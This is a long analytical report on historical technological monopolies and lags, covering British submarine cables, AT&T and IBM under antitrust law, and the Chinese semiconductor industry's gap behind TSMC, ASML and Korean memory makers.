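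The government had a good military reason, because anyone with a receiver could listen to a radio message, whereas a spy had to get physical access to a cable. In the Second World War British cable messages stayed secret, while the Allies regularly read German and Japanese radio traffic. British and Australian forces cut enemy cables partly to force the enemy to send more messages by radio. Radio ended Britain's power to keep other countries from communicating over long distances, but it also gave British codebreakers more messages to intercept.

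### Tenure and lag

Estimates of how long Britain controlled submarine cables depend on what we count. Its dominance on the North Atlantic was short, since an American firm had half the traffic about twenty years after the first lasting cable. Worldwide, Porcellacchia and colleagues date British dominance from the 1860s to 1945, or about eighty years. Britain's ability to cut a rival off from most of the world matters more for judging how long such power lasts, and it lasted roughly forty to fifty years. It began in about 1870, when the network first reached other continents, and faded as long-wave radio spread between 1907 and 1923.

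Lag is a poor measure of Britain's control of submarine cables. Siemens & Halske was in the cable business in the 1850s, so the lag before a foreign firm could make cables was close to zero. The lag before a German factory could make and lay one across the Atlantic was thirty-eight years, from 1866 to 1904. Neither figure shows when Germany could do without British cables, which in practice had to wait for radio. German companies lacked landing sites, enough paying traffic and a navy that could protect the lines, and better engineering would not have supplied any of these.

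Cables also lasted so long that the first country to build a network could keep most of it for decades. In 1920 the British government opened negotiations to buy an Atlantic cable from 1874. It broke down so often that Western Union had just given up its lease, but the price was still £570,000, a little over half the value of a new cable.

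## AT&T and IBM: how two long monopolies declined

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran most of the telephones in the United States for most of a century, and International Business Machines (IBM) dominated computing from the 1950s into the 1980s. As with British submarine cables, other firms could make much the same equipment for most of that time, but customers had strong reasons to stay with the leader. The US government had the power to break up both companies and sued each of them repeatedly, but it broke up only AT&T.

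### The telephone patents and the independent companies

Alexander Graham Bell's company held two basic telephone patents, from 1876 and 1877. According to Mises Wire, they expired in March 1893 and January 1894. Until then, nobody could legally offer telephone service without the company's permission. It sued many of those who tried, and by 1899 it had won more than six hundred patent cases, according to American Heritage's *1885 One Hundred Years Ago*. In 1885 it founded AT&T to build long-distance lines, and AT&T later became the parent of the whole group, the Bell System.

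When Bell's patents expired, telephones were still rare. AT&T data in Purple Motes' *early U.S. telephone competition* show 266,000 at the start of 1894, 89 percent of them operated by Bell. Roughly 6,000 independent companies then entered the market, most of them in towns Bell had never wired, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. By the start of 1908 the country had 6.1 million telephones, and Bell's share had fallen to 50 percent. *The Competitive Years* gives Bell an even smaller share, with 1.28 million customers against more than 2 million for the independents a little over ten years after the patents expired.

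Bell's revenue per telephone fell by about half over the same period, after adjusting for inflation. AT&T denied that competition was the reason. Its 1909 annual report compared cities where it had a rival with cities where it had none, and found that revenue per telephone had fallen about equally in both. Purple Motes objects that this comparison leaves out all the towns that had no telephones in 1894 and got them because companies were competing for new customers. Bell may also have cut its rates in some cities to keep rivals out, in which case competition lowered prices even where Bell was alone.

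### How Bell won its customers back

Bell and independent exchanges in the same town did not connect with each other, so a shop that wanted calls from everyone had to rent two telephones. Mueller argues in *Universal Service* (1997) that this refusal to connect made the telephone network spread faster. Each side had to compete on how many people its subscribers could call, so it had a reason to wire new places before the other did.

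In the long run the arrangement favored Bell, because it owned the long-distance lines. An independent company could sell a farmer a telephone but could not connect him to a distant city. To match Bell, the independents would have needed lines between many cities at once. Gabel (1994), in *Competition in a Network Industry*, attributes Bell's recovery to a "predatory response" to the newcomers. He thinks it worked because regulations and difficulty raising capital kept challengers from entering all of Bell's markets at the same time. Unlike a company with one city, a company that operates in hundreds can lose money in a few of them for years.

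Theodore Vail, AT&T's president from 1907, wanted a single telephone system for the whole country. He argued that it was wasteful for two companies to string wires down the same street, and that one regulated company could do better. AT&T bought many independent phone companies and refused to connect others to its network. It also bought about 30 percent of Western Union, the dominant telegraph company.

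By 1913 the federal government was threatening AT&T with an antitrust suit. That December an AT&T vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, offered concessions in a letter to the attorney general, who accepted them. Under the Kingsbury Commitment, AT&T would sell its Western Union shares, stop buying competing telephone companies if federal regulators objected, and let independents use its long-distance lines.

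These promises did AT&T little harm. Independents could connect only for calls between exchanges more than fifty miles apart, at an extra ten cents a call, and the whole call had to travel over Bell's wires. In 1917 the Justice Department agreed that Bell could buy a competitor if it sold the same number of telephones to independents elsewhere. The companies used this rule to trade territory, until most towns had one system. In 1921 Congress let telephone companies merge with the approval of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which granted 271 of 274 requests by 1934. Bell's share of American telephones rose from 64 percent in 1921 to 83 percent in 1939, when it also had 98 percent of the long-distance wire.

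Bell lost half its market within fifteen years of losing its patents, then regained most of it over the next thirty. Anyone could make a telephone by then, so Bell's recovery came much more from its network than from any secret about how telephones worked.

### The 1949 suit and the Defense Department

The Bell System also made its own equipment. Its local companies bought all their equipment from a subsidiary, Western Electric, which therefore had more than 90 percent of the American market for telephone equipment. A second subsidiary, Bell Labs, did the research. It employed 6,000 people in 1950 and invented the transistor, the electronic switch from which the chip industry later grew.

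In January 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment by competitive bidding and to license its patents to everyone at reasonable rates. The outcome was much milder. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) attributes this largely to the Department of Defense. Bell Labs had worked on radar during the Second World War, and the Bell System ran the Sandia laboratory, which developed nuclear weapons. With the department's support, AT&T got the case frozen in 1952 on the grounds that the country needed the company for the Korean War.

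After Dwight Eisenhower took office in 1953, the attorney general asked AT&T which concessions it could make "with no real injury" to itself. AT&T offered to license its patents. The secretary of defense wrote to the attorney general that separating Western Electric would harm vital national interests. In January 1956 the government and AT&T settled through a consent decree, a binding agreement that a court approves without a trial. AT&T kept Western Electric. In return it had to license its existing patents for free to nearly everyone and stay out of every business except telecommunications. A congressional subcommittee investigated the decree and in 1959 called it "devoid of merit."

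### What happened when Bell's patents became free

The decree opened 7,820 patents, 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force, to free use. (Langlois puts the number at about 8,600.) Watzinger and colleagues used the decree to test whether a dominant firm's patents hold back other inventors. A new patent has to cite the older ones it builds on, so they counted how often other companies cited Bell's patents before and after the decree.

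Citations might have risen anyway, for example because electronics was booming. The economists therefore matched each Bell patent with other owners' patents from the same year and technical class that had received the same number of citations by 1949. They used only Bell patents from before 1949, so the lawsuit could not have influenced what Bell chose to patent. This left 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 comparison patents.

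The two groups received about the same number of citations each year from 1949 to 1954. Bell's patents received more in 1955, a year before the decree but after AT&T had offered the government to license all its patents for reasonable royalties. By 1960 the groups were level again. The average patent in the sample expired around then, so inventors could use the comparison patents freely too. Over its first five years, the decree raised citations to Bell's patents by 17 percent, or about 1,000. Young and small companies and individual inventors cited them 32 percent more, but large, old companies only about 6 percent more. Before the decree Bell had charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of the sales price, and small firms were probably at a disadvantage when negotiating with it.

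There was no such increase in telecommunications, the industry the government had sued over. About 42 percent of the patents were in that industry, but a company that used them to design a better telephone had almost no one to sell it to, because Bell's local companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other manufacturers' telephones. In the other industries, Bell supplied technology but did not control the customers. The published version of the study, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), likewise finds a lasting rise in innovation only outside telecommunications.

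Langlois, in *Memes and Myths of Antitrust*, gives the decree much less credit, saying that it only formalized what AT&T was already doing. AT&T bought huge amounts of electrical equipment and stood to gain if its suppliers improved on its inventions. In 1952, four years before the decree, 35 firms paid $25,000 each to attend a Bell Labs symposium on the transistor. But the government had been suing AT&T for three years by then, so the symposium doesn't show how freely the company would have shared its technology without a lawsuit. The rise in citations from 1955 on also suggests that compulsory licensing gave small firms something they hadn't had before. The transistor patents came too late for the main sample, so Watzinger and colleagues rely on a separate case study, from which they conclude that the lawsuit made the transistor spread faster.

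### Carterfone, MCI and the break-up of AT&T

The equipment monopoly began to weaken only when regulators gave other manufacturers access to Bell's customers. Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold the Carterfone, which let someone on a two-way radio talk to someone on the telephone. AT&T's rules forbade customers to attach it. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) struck down those rules, and customers could then connect equipment that Western Electric had not made, as long as it did not harm the network.

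Long-distance service opened up to competition in a similar way. In 1963 MCI, a small company, applied to carry business calls between Chicago and St. Louis by microwave radio, which needed a chain of towers instead of a continuous cable. AT&T had used microwave links since the 1940s, but its pricing made the business attractive to a newcomer. To help avoid a break-up in the 1950s, AT&T had agreed to shift costs from local service to long distance, which kept local bills down and long-distance charges high. A company that carried only long-distance calls could therefore undercut it. The FCC didn't approve MCI's application until 1969, and MCI still needed Bell's local lines to reach its customers.

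The Justice Department sued again in 1974. AT&T settled after about eight years of litigation, and on January 1, 1984, it gave up its local telephone companies. It kept the long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Labs. Langlois regards the break-up as more an act of deregulation than of antitrust. AT&T's managers had come to resent the 1956 decree, which kept them out of computing, and the settlement freed them from it. AT&T probably did have its own reasons to settle, but it had fought for most of the century to keep its system whole, and it is hard to see why it would have given up its local companies without the suit.

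New technology gave AT&T's rivals a cheap way to enter the market, but they could do little with it until the government made AT&T connect them to its network. IBM's competitors never needed that kind of access, so the effect of antitrust on computing is harder to judge.

### IBM and the System/360

IBM made its first fortune leasing punched-card machines to businesses and government agencies, and moved into electronic computers in the 1950s. By the mid-1960s, seven smaller American companies, known in the industry as the seven dwarfs, competed with it in mainframes (large computers that serve a whole organization). The government later estimated that IBM took about 70 percent of annual revenue from general-purpose computers. Truth on the Market's *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (2020) puts its share at about 50 percent for 1969. Some of the difference probably comes from what each estimate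 counted as a computer, since including more kinds of equipment lowers IBM's share.

IBM also signed a consent decree in January 1956. It had to offer its machines for sale as well as for lease, and to license its patents at reasonable rates. Thomas Watson Jr., who became chief executive that year, was quite happy with the terms, because they mostly concerned punched cards and he wanted to move on to electronics. According to Langlois, IBM could also avoid sharing technology by using its inventions in its own machines and not selling them separately.

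In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers that ran the same programs. Until then a company that outgrew its computer usually had to rewrite its programs for the next one. With the 360 it could move up to a larger model and keep its programs and data. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) reports that every manager of an existing IBM computer line opposed the project. Yet the 360 and its successors earned more than any other computer line for over two decades.

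Customers could move between IBM's compatible machines easily, but switching to a rival was expensive because they had to rewrite years of software. The rival's machine had to be good enough to justify that work. Control Data, one of the seven dwarfs, built computers that were faster than IBM's for the most demanding calculations, but most customers stayed with IBM. They knew IBM's salespeople, who understood their business, and buying from IBM didn't put their jobs at risk.

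Other firms tried to build machines compatible with IBM's system. RCA announced a series that could run many 360 programs in December 1964, eight months after IBM announced the 360, but it left the computer business in 1971. Smaller companies did well selling disk drives and other parts that plugged into IBM's computers. In 1975 a company founded by Gene Amdahl, who had led the design of the 360, delivered a large computer that ran IBM's software unchanged. These compatible machines took sales from IBM, but IBM still controlled the standard they had to follow.

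### Unbundling and the thirteen-year suit

IBM had always included software and programming help in the price of its computers. In late 1968, with another antitrust suit looming, its general counsel advised Watson that this practice was a glaring violation of the law and that IBM would lose in court. Watson decided to sell software separately, or "unbundle" it, and in June 1969 IBM offered its first seventeen programs for lease on their own. Once IBM charged for software, other companies could compete with it. In *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow*, Wu considers unbundling the clearest benefit of the antitrust case.

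Langlois thinks that IBM would have unbundled anyway, but more slowly. Customers who bought compatible hardware from other companies were using IBM's software without paying for it, and IBM could charge them only by pricing the software separately. An IBM engineer who took part in the decision remembered both competition and fear of a suit as motives. The threat of prosecution therefore brought unbundling forward by an unknown number of years. In any case, the effect of unbundling was slow to appear. As late as 1987, American companies took in only $5.9 billion from packaged software.

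The offer didn't satisfy the Justice Department, which had sued in January 1969. The department wanted to break up IBM, which it accused of tying software to hardware, selling some computers without hope of profit just to hurt competitors, and announcing products IBM knew it could not deliver on time. The trial started only in 1975 and lasted six years. IBM called 856 witnesses, and the government's side of the case alone filled 104,000 pages of transcript. In January 1982 a new administration dropped the case as without merit, on the same day it announced the settlement with AT&T.

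### Whether the suit or new kinds of computer did more

While lawyers argued about mainframes, other companies were selling smaller machines. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold minicomputers to engineers, then approached IBM's corporate customers. IBM responded with its 4300 series. The mainframe division insisted that the new computers be partly compatible with its own, and IBM priced them below its mainframes but above DEC's machines. Most customers preferred DEC and other alternatives.

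IBM's managers learned from this failure. In 1980, when office workers were starting to buy Apple computers, IBM set up a separate unit in Florida to build a personal computer (PC) in one year. The unit bought parts from outside suppliers, including processors from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft, then a tiny company. IBM did not ask Microsoft for exclusive rights. The PC was a success, with 26 percent of the market in 1983. But other companies could buy the same processor and operating system, and within about five years IBM had lost control of the standard it had set. By 1986, more than half of new IBM-compatible PCs came from other companies.

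Wu suspects that fear of antitrust explains why IBM gave Microsoft such good terms and never bought it. Journalists and historians have described how IBM's lawyers reviewed even technical decisions during the suit and forbade executives to discuss market share. Langlois answers that the PC appeared just as IBM was beating the government, and that almost nobody at IBM thought a hobbyists' machine could threaten mainframes. His timing is slightly off, because IBM made its deal with Microsoft more than a year before the government dropped the suit. But Wu himself reports that IBM offered to buy a competing operating system outright, which it would hardly have done if it had been too frightened to own one.

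Bresnahan and colleagues argue that IBM lost the PC market partly because its mainframe business was so valuable and conflicted with its new PC business. The two businesses had to share IBM's reputation, but their customers wanted different things. Mainframe customers valued careful, slow development and a system that IBM controlled from end to end. PC buyers wanted quick improvement and parts from many suppliers. As the PC grew more important, mainframe managers wanted IBM to design it to support their own products. Top management eventually gave them control, and the PC unit could no longer behave like the start-ups it had to compete with.

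The decline in IBM's overall share does not settle how much the antitrust suit mattered. Truth on the Market, which opposes the suit, reports that IBM's share fell from about 50 percent in 1969 to 37 percent in 1982, and that IBM lowered its prices to win customers back only after the case ended. This suggests that the suit restrained IBM, though customers paid higher prices as a result. Crandall and Jackson, in *Antitrust in High-Tech Industries* (2011), doubt that a case the government dropped could have contributed much to the changes in the industry. Wu points out that they overlook unbundling.

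New kinds of computer probably did more than the government's antitrust suit to weaken IBM. The government aimed its suit at mainframes, and IBM still dominated mainframes when the suit ended. IBM lost its hold on computing because minicomputers and PCs did work that customers had once needed a mainframe for. The suit may well have made it easier for small companies to sell software and compatible equipment, and perhaps for Microsoft to stay independent. But the PC industry that IBM lost control of would not have existed without cheap microprocessors.

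### Copying by Japan and the Soviet Union

Firms outside the United States also wanted IBM's designs. Hitachi built computers that ran IBM software, and it could not finish a new model until it knew how IBM's latest one behaved. In June 1982 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) revealed that its agents had posed as consultants in California and offered secret IBM documents to employees of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric. Hitachi had paid more than $500,000. It pleaded guilty the next year, and the court fined it $10,000. Hitachi was already a capable computer maker, so the documents would mainly have saved it time.

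The Soviet Union copied IBM on a much larger scale. In the late 1960s it chose the System/360 as the model for Ryad, a family of computers it developed with its East European allies. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, the planners hoped to save time and money and to use the many existing IBM programs. *Time* reported that Soviet agents had apparently smuggled an IBM 360 out of West Germany. The CIA judged that the Ryad engineers learned more from IBM's technical documents, many of which anyone could obtain, than from taking its machines apart.

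The Soviet bloc's Ryad program succeeded in mass-producing a compatible family of computers. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) describes the family as effectively a reverse-engineered IBM 360, and as backward by Western and Japanese standards. The program ran at least three years behind schedule, and when the first machines came out in the early 1970s, IBM had already replaced the 360 with a newer line.

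The gap had not closed by the mid-1980s. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead at three years or more in internal memory and more than ten years in the best magnetic storage. An American company had delivered the first commercial supercomputer in 1976, and the CIA did not expect a Soviet one before 1985.

One reason is that copying took time, and IBM kept developing its computers in the meantime. By choosing IBM's design, the Soviet bloc also committed itself to following IBM's later changes, since its new computers had to run the programs it had written for the old ones. A second reason is that making a computer takes more than knowing how it works. A fast disk drive needs precise parts and reliable factories, and an engineer can't learn to mass-produce one by looking at a finished drive. Philadelphia had much the same problem in 1783, when nobody there could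 assemble the spinning mule. The CIA noted that Soviet scientists had built electronic computers almost as early as Western scientists, but that Soviet industry could not keep up in quantity or quality.

The Soviets also had difficulty using the machines well. Another CIA assessment estimated that Soviet military and industrial use of computers was roughly ten years behind the West's and far less efficient. IBM had thousands of people who helped customers with their systems, and competitors who would take those customers if it neglected them. Soviet factories had nothing comparable. In Time magazine's view, the Soviet working environment discouraged experimentation, which computing depends on. Hitachi and other Japanese firms, by contrast, used what they learned from IBM to build machines that sold outside Japan.

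### Customers, governments and the pace of the law

IBM's dominance at home did not depend on the long Soviet lag. American and Japanese rivals could match most of what IBM sold within a few years, sometimes within months, but IBM kept the majority of mainframe customers for over two decades. Bell's hold on its customers lasted even longer. Any American company was free to make telephones from 1894, yet Bell still had 83 percent of the country's telephones 45 years later. In the terms used for the cable companies, both firms had a long tenure and a short lag. Bell also controlled a chokepoint, since rivals could reach most telephone users only through its network.

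This gave the two companies large profits and some ability to keep competitors out, but no power over the American government. In 1956 AT&T had 598,000 employees and was by far the largest private corporation in the world by assets. It still had to ask officials for favorable terms, and when the government insisted on a break-up in 1982, AT&T complied. Its best protection was that the Defense Department needed it. A government that came to depend on one AI company for its defense might be just as reluctant to weaken that company.

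The lawsuits themselves moved very slowly.

| Company | Suit filed | Suit ended | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 1949 | 1956 | Free patent licenses, but AT&T kept Western Electric |
| IBM | 1952 | 1956 | Sales as well as leases, and patent licenses at reasonable rates |
| IBM | 1969 | 1982 | Government dropped the case |
| AT&T | 1974 | 1982 | AT&T gave up its local companies in 1984 |

Even the quickest of these cases took about four years. A company that needed only a year or two to turn a lead into lasting power would have done so before the case ended. But the government could act faster when it thought the matter urgent. In the summer of 1918, during the First World War, Congress authorized a takeover of the telephone system, and within weeks the Post Office was running it. The government returned the system a year later.

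## Leadership in semiconductor manufacturing

AT&T and IBM kept most of their customers long after other companies could make similar equipment. Advanced computer chips are much harder to make than telephones, and a newcomer can spend ten years and billions of dollars without matching the leaders. Yet the lead has changed hands several times since 1970, in both memory chips and processors. The big exception is the machine that prints the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML sells it, and China has been trying for years to build its own.

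### How a factory makes a chip

A chip is a piece of silicon that can hold many billions of transistors. To make chips, a factory coats a silicon disk, called a wafer, with a thin layer of material and a light-sensitive film. It uses a lithography machine to project a pattern onto the film, then etches the pattern into the layer underneath. It repeats this many times before cutting the wafer into separate chips. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute paper that calls for stricter export controls, counts more than 80 lithography steps for a modern processor. Etching, cleaning and measuring bring the total to many hundreds of steps, and a wafer can spend two or three months in the factory.

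One bad step can ruin a chip, so small error rates compound. If a process has 1,000 steps and each leaves 99.9 percent of the chips intact, only 37 percent work at the end. At 99.99 percent per step, 90 percent work. Engineers call this share the yield, and it largely determines whether a factory makes money. They raise it by running wafers, looking for defects and adjusting settings, and much of what they learn is never written down. Intel had so much trouble reproducing its own processes at new sites that it adopted a policy called Copy Exactly, under which each new factory duplicated the first down to the plumbing, something competitors can't do without access to the original.

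### Memory chips: from the United States to Japan and South Korea

In 1970 Intel introduced the first commercially successful dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the type of chip that holds a computer's working data. Intel's share of DRAM sales fell from more than 80 percent in 1974 to about 1 percent in 1984, and it left the business in 1985.

Intel lost its first customers to other American companies, but in the 1980s Japanese firms overtook them all. From 1976 to 1980 the Japanese government paid for part of a joint research program with Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. These large companies could borrow cheaply, and they kept building factories during recessions, when American firms cut back. Their chips were also more reliable. Hewlett-Packard, which bought memory from both countries, reported in 1980 that the American chips failed several times as often.

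Japanese companies' share of the DRAM market peaked at about 80 percent in the late 1980s. Japan passed the United States in total chip sales in 1986 and held about half the world market in 1988. By 1993 the United States was ahead again, so Japan led for about seven years.

The American government had intervened in the meantime. In a 1986 agreement, Japan promised to stop selling chips below cost and to open its own market. In 1987 American chipmakers set up Sematech, a research consortium to which the government contributed $100 million a year. How much either measure helped is unclear, because the United States never won back most of the memory market. Its recovery came largely from other products, above all Intel's processors for personal computers. Much of the memory business went to South Korea. Samsung began making DRAM in 1983 with a design licensed from the American firm Micron,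 and by 1992 Samsung was the world's largest DRAM producer.

A newcomer could rise that quickly because a new generation of DRAM arrived about every three years and required new equipment. The leader had to invest again each time, and a rival with enough money could start with the next generation. Samsung could also buy the same machines as everyone else, which Chinese firms can't do today.

### Intel's lead in processors and its loss to TSMC

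Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design, opened in 1987 with backing from Taiwan's government. For about its first twenty-five years, its technology trailed Intel's, though rarely by more than about three years. In 2012 Intel started selling processors with a new three-dimensional transistor, which TSMC didn't produce in volume until 2015.

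The industry labels each generation of its technology with a length in nanometers (nm), although the labels no longer match any actual measurement on the chip. Intel planned its 10 nm process for 2016 but could not produce it in volume until 2019, because it had tried to shrink too many features at once and yields stayed low. TSMC took smaller steps, funded by steady orders from Apple and other phone companies, and began mass production of its comparable 7 nm process in 2018. Intel went from three years ahead to at least a year behind in well under a decade.

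Intel helped pay for the technology that TSMC later used to extend its lead. It funded research on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography from 1997 and bought 15 percent of ASML in 2012. But ASML also sold its EUV machines to Intel's competitors, and TSMC put EUV into production in 2019, four years before Intel did.

### ASML's monopoly on EUV machines

Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nm. The best of them, called immersion machines, sharpen the image by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. EUV has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and nearly every material absorbs it, including air and glass, so an EUV machine must work in a vacuum and guide the light with mirrors. A laser produces the light by vaporizing 50,000 droplets of tin per second. If one of the mirrors were as large as Germany, its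 biggest imperfection would be less than a millimeter high (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026, *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*). EUV machines have more than 100,000 parts and cost $150 million to $400 million each.

ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001. The company told Reuters that it then needed nearly two decades and billions of euros before the technology produced commercial chips in 2019 (*Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*, 2025). Its main competitors had been the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, which took the lead in lithography from American companies in the 1980s. When American national laboratories and chipmakers began a joint EUV program in the late 1990s, the US government admitted ASML but kept out Nikon and Canon, which both later gave up on EUV.

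A second supplier would have trouble recovering its costs even if it could build an EUV machine. Only a handful of companies make chips advanced enough to need EUV, and they have designed their processes around ASML's equipment. A second supplier would also need mirrors. ASML buys its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, which takes months to make each one and says it sells lithography optics to nobody else.

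The United States began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China, and the Netherlands has banned their export to China since 2019. ASML told Reuters that it has never sold one to a Chinese customer. In 2022 the United States also restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. AEI explains that Washington has some leverage over ASML because the machines contain American parts, such as light sources from California. Restricting China's access still depends on several governments, because the Netherlands, Germany and Japan all have companies that China would like to buy from.

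The controls on DUV machines came later and left gaps. In January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly agreed to restrict some of them, but the Dutch rules did not cover all the advanced models until September 2024. Chinese companies stocked up in the meantime. By AEI's figures, they bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024, 70 percent of those ASML sold that year.

### What SMIC can make without EUV

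Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, uses its DUV machines for work that TSMC does with EUV. It splits a fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them one after another, a technique called multi-patterning. Each extra exposure takes time and can be slightly misaligned with the last. SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by 2022. Its newest process, N+3, appeared in late 2025 in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. TechInsights took the chip apart and confirmed that it was made with N+3 (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025).

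Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, compared a Huawei processor made by SMIC with one that TSMC had made on its N6 process, which uses some EUV. SMIC's chip has 113.4 million transistors per square millimeter, slightly more than the 107.7 million in TSMC's. Huawei's chip still performs only about as well as the processors in the best Android phones of three years earlier. Its fastest core uses 4.5 watts, while a low-power core in an Apple chip does 20 percent more work using 1 watt. The difference comes partly from Huawei's designs and partly from the newer TSMC processes that Apple uses.

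TSMC began producing N6 in 2020, so SMIC was about five years behind in transistor density. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) also puts the lag at about five years. It quotes G. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights, who said Chinese chipmakers were still "two generations behind", as they had been five and ten years earlier. This constant lag means SMIC has improved as fast as the leaders, even though it cannot buy the best machines. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that its next process could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm generation, also from 2020, without EUV. They expect each further step to be more expensive and harder to control. AEI cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent.

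Low yields are a bigger problem for AI chips than for phone chips, because AI chips are larger. Suppose a wafer has on average one fatal defect for every two square centimeters, scattered at random. The chance that a chip of area *A* (in square centimeters) has no defect is e^(−*A*/2). That is 50 percent for a chip the size of the Kirin 9030, about 1.4 square centimeters, and 2 percent for an AI chip of 8 square centimeters. Designers can reduce the loss by switching off faulty parts or by joining several smaller chips, but TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that N+3 is not a workable process for large AI chips.

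Sources disagree somewhat about how many AI chips China can make on its older 7 nm processes. AEI calculates that the immersion machines Chinese companies bought in 2024 alone could process several million 7 nm wafers a year, far more than Huawei needs. But this calculation counts only machine hours and largely leaves out the rest of the factory. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate problem for Chinese AI companies than chip design. AEI itself puts China's current output at only 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the American-led industry. Most of the 800,000 AI processors that Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025 used silicon that TSMC had made before the sanctions.

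### China's lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory

China has made the most progress with DUV machines. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reports that by July 2026 China had started producing its own immersion models for limited commercial use. ASML began selling such machines roughly twenty years earlier. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a Financial Times report that SMIC and Huawei are testing the leading machine, made by the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng. It reportedly uses Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it supplies only ASML. If the machine does use them, access to optics still limits China, although some lenses are getting through.

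The EUV program is much further from production. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. Former ASML engineers built it, partly from components of older ASML machines. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

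In October 2026 a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it promised to commercialize within three to five years. The Korean experts in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. They think such announcements are partly meant to attract funding and to persuade the United States that its controls are futile. The two forecasts are closer than they look, because a laboratory machine might print a working chip in 2030 and still be years away from running day and night in a factory, as ASML's prototype was in 2001.

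AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM that deliver data very quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, are the largest suppliers. In October 2026 China's main DRAM maker, CXMT, was reportedly about to start producing HBM3E, a recent generation, with yields of only 20 to 30 percent (Hess, 2026, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*). A Korean news report, *턱밑까지 쫓아온 中 메모리···HBM 세대 격차 한 단계, 기술 격차는 3년* (신, 2026), puts CXMT three to five years behind the Korean companies in yield and performance. As of late November no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei was shipping its own HBM but would not name the manufacturer.

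| Technology | China's position in 2026 | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | A prototype that produces light | At least 9 to 11 years, if it makes chips in 2028–2030 |
| Processors | SMIC's N+3, about as dense as TSMC's N6 | About 5 years |
| Chips for AI data centers | Limited output on 7 nm processes | 5 to 10 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | HBM3E at low yields | 3 to 5 years |

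The estimate for data centers comes from Chinese chip executives in the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese chip industry leaders admit the country lags five to ten years*. They may have had reasons to exaggerate, since they were discussing investment priorities. The EUV figure starts from 2019, when ASML's machines produced their first commercial chips.

### What stolen trade secrets gained the thieves

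SMIC opened in 2000 and hired many TSMC engineers. In 2005 it paid $175 million to settle a lawsuit over stolen process technology. TSMC then accused it of breaking the settlement. A California jury found in 2009 that SMIC had misused TSMC's secrets, and SMIC agreed to pay another $200 million and give TSMC some of its shares. The secrets probably saved SMIC years when it was starting out. But TSMC kept developing new processes, and according to Hutcheson, SMIC always remained at least two generations behind.

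CXMT may have gained more. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing Samsung's 18 nm DRAM process to the company. CXMT has since moved to newer generations. Ahmad and Wagner opened several of Huawei's latest phones and found Samsung memory in some and CXMT memory, only about one generation older, in others. A company that can already run a memory factory is well placed to use a stolen process, as Hitachi was with IBM's documents, but the court case does not show how much of CXMT's later progress came from Samsung.

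ASML won an $845 million judgment in 2019 over the theft of software that adjusts chip patterns before printing. It may never collect most of the money. According to Reuters, the defendant, a former engineer, filed for bankruptcy and now works in Beijing with government support. The stolen software could help a competitor sell a rival program, but nobody could build an EUV machine from it.

China recruited engineers to help copy ASML's machine. From 2019 it offered chip experts working abroad signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000) and help with buying a home. The Shenzhen laboratory gave its recruits false names. People who know the project told Reuters that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without ASML's former staff. Recruiting someone who has left a company is usually legal, and Reuters could not establish whether ASML had sued any of the recruits.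 However, the recruits' knowledge of light sources does not help much with the mirrors, which Zeiss makes.

### Why chip lags last years and AI model lags last months

China's AI developers are much closer to the leaders than its chipmakers are. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months, caused partly by the chip shortage.

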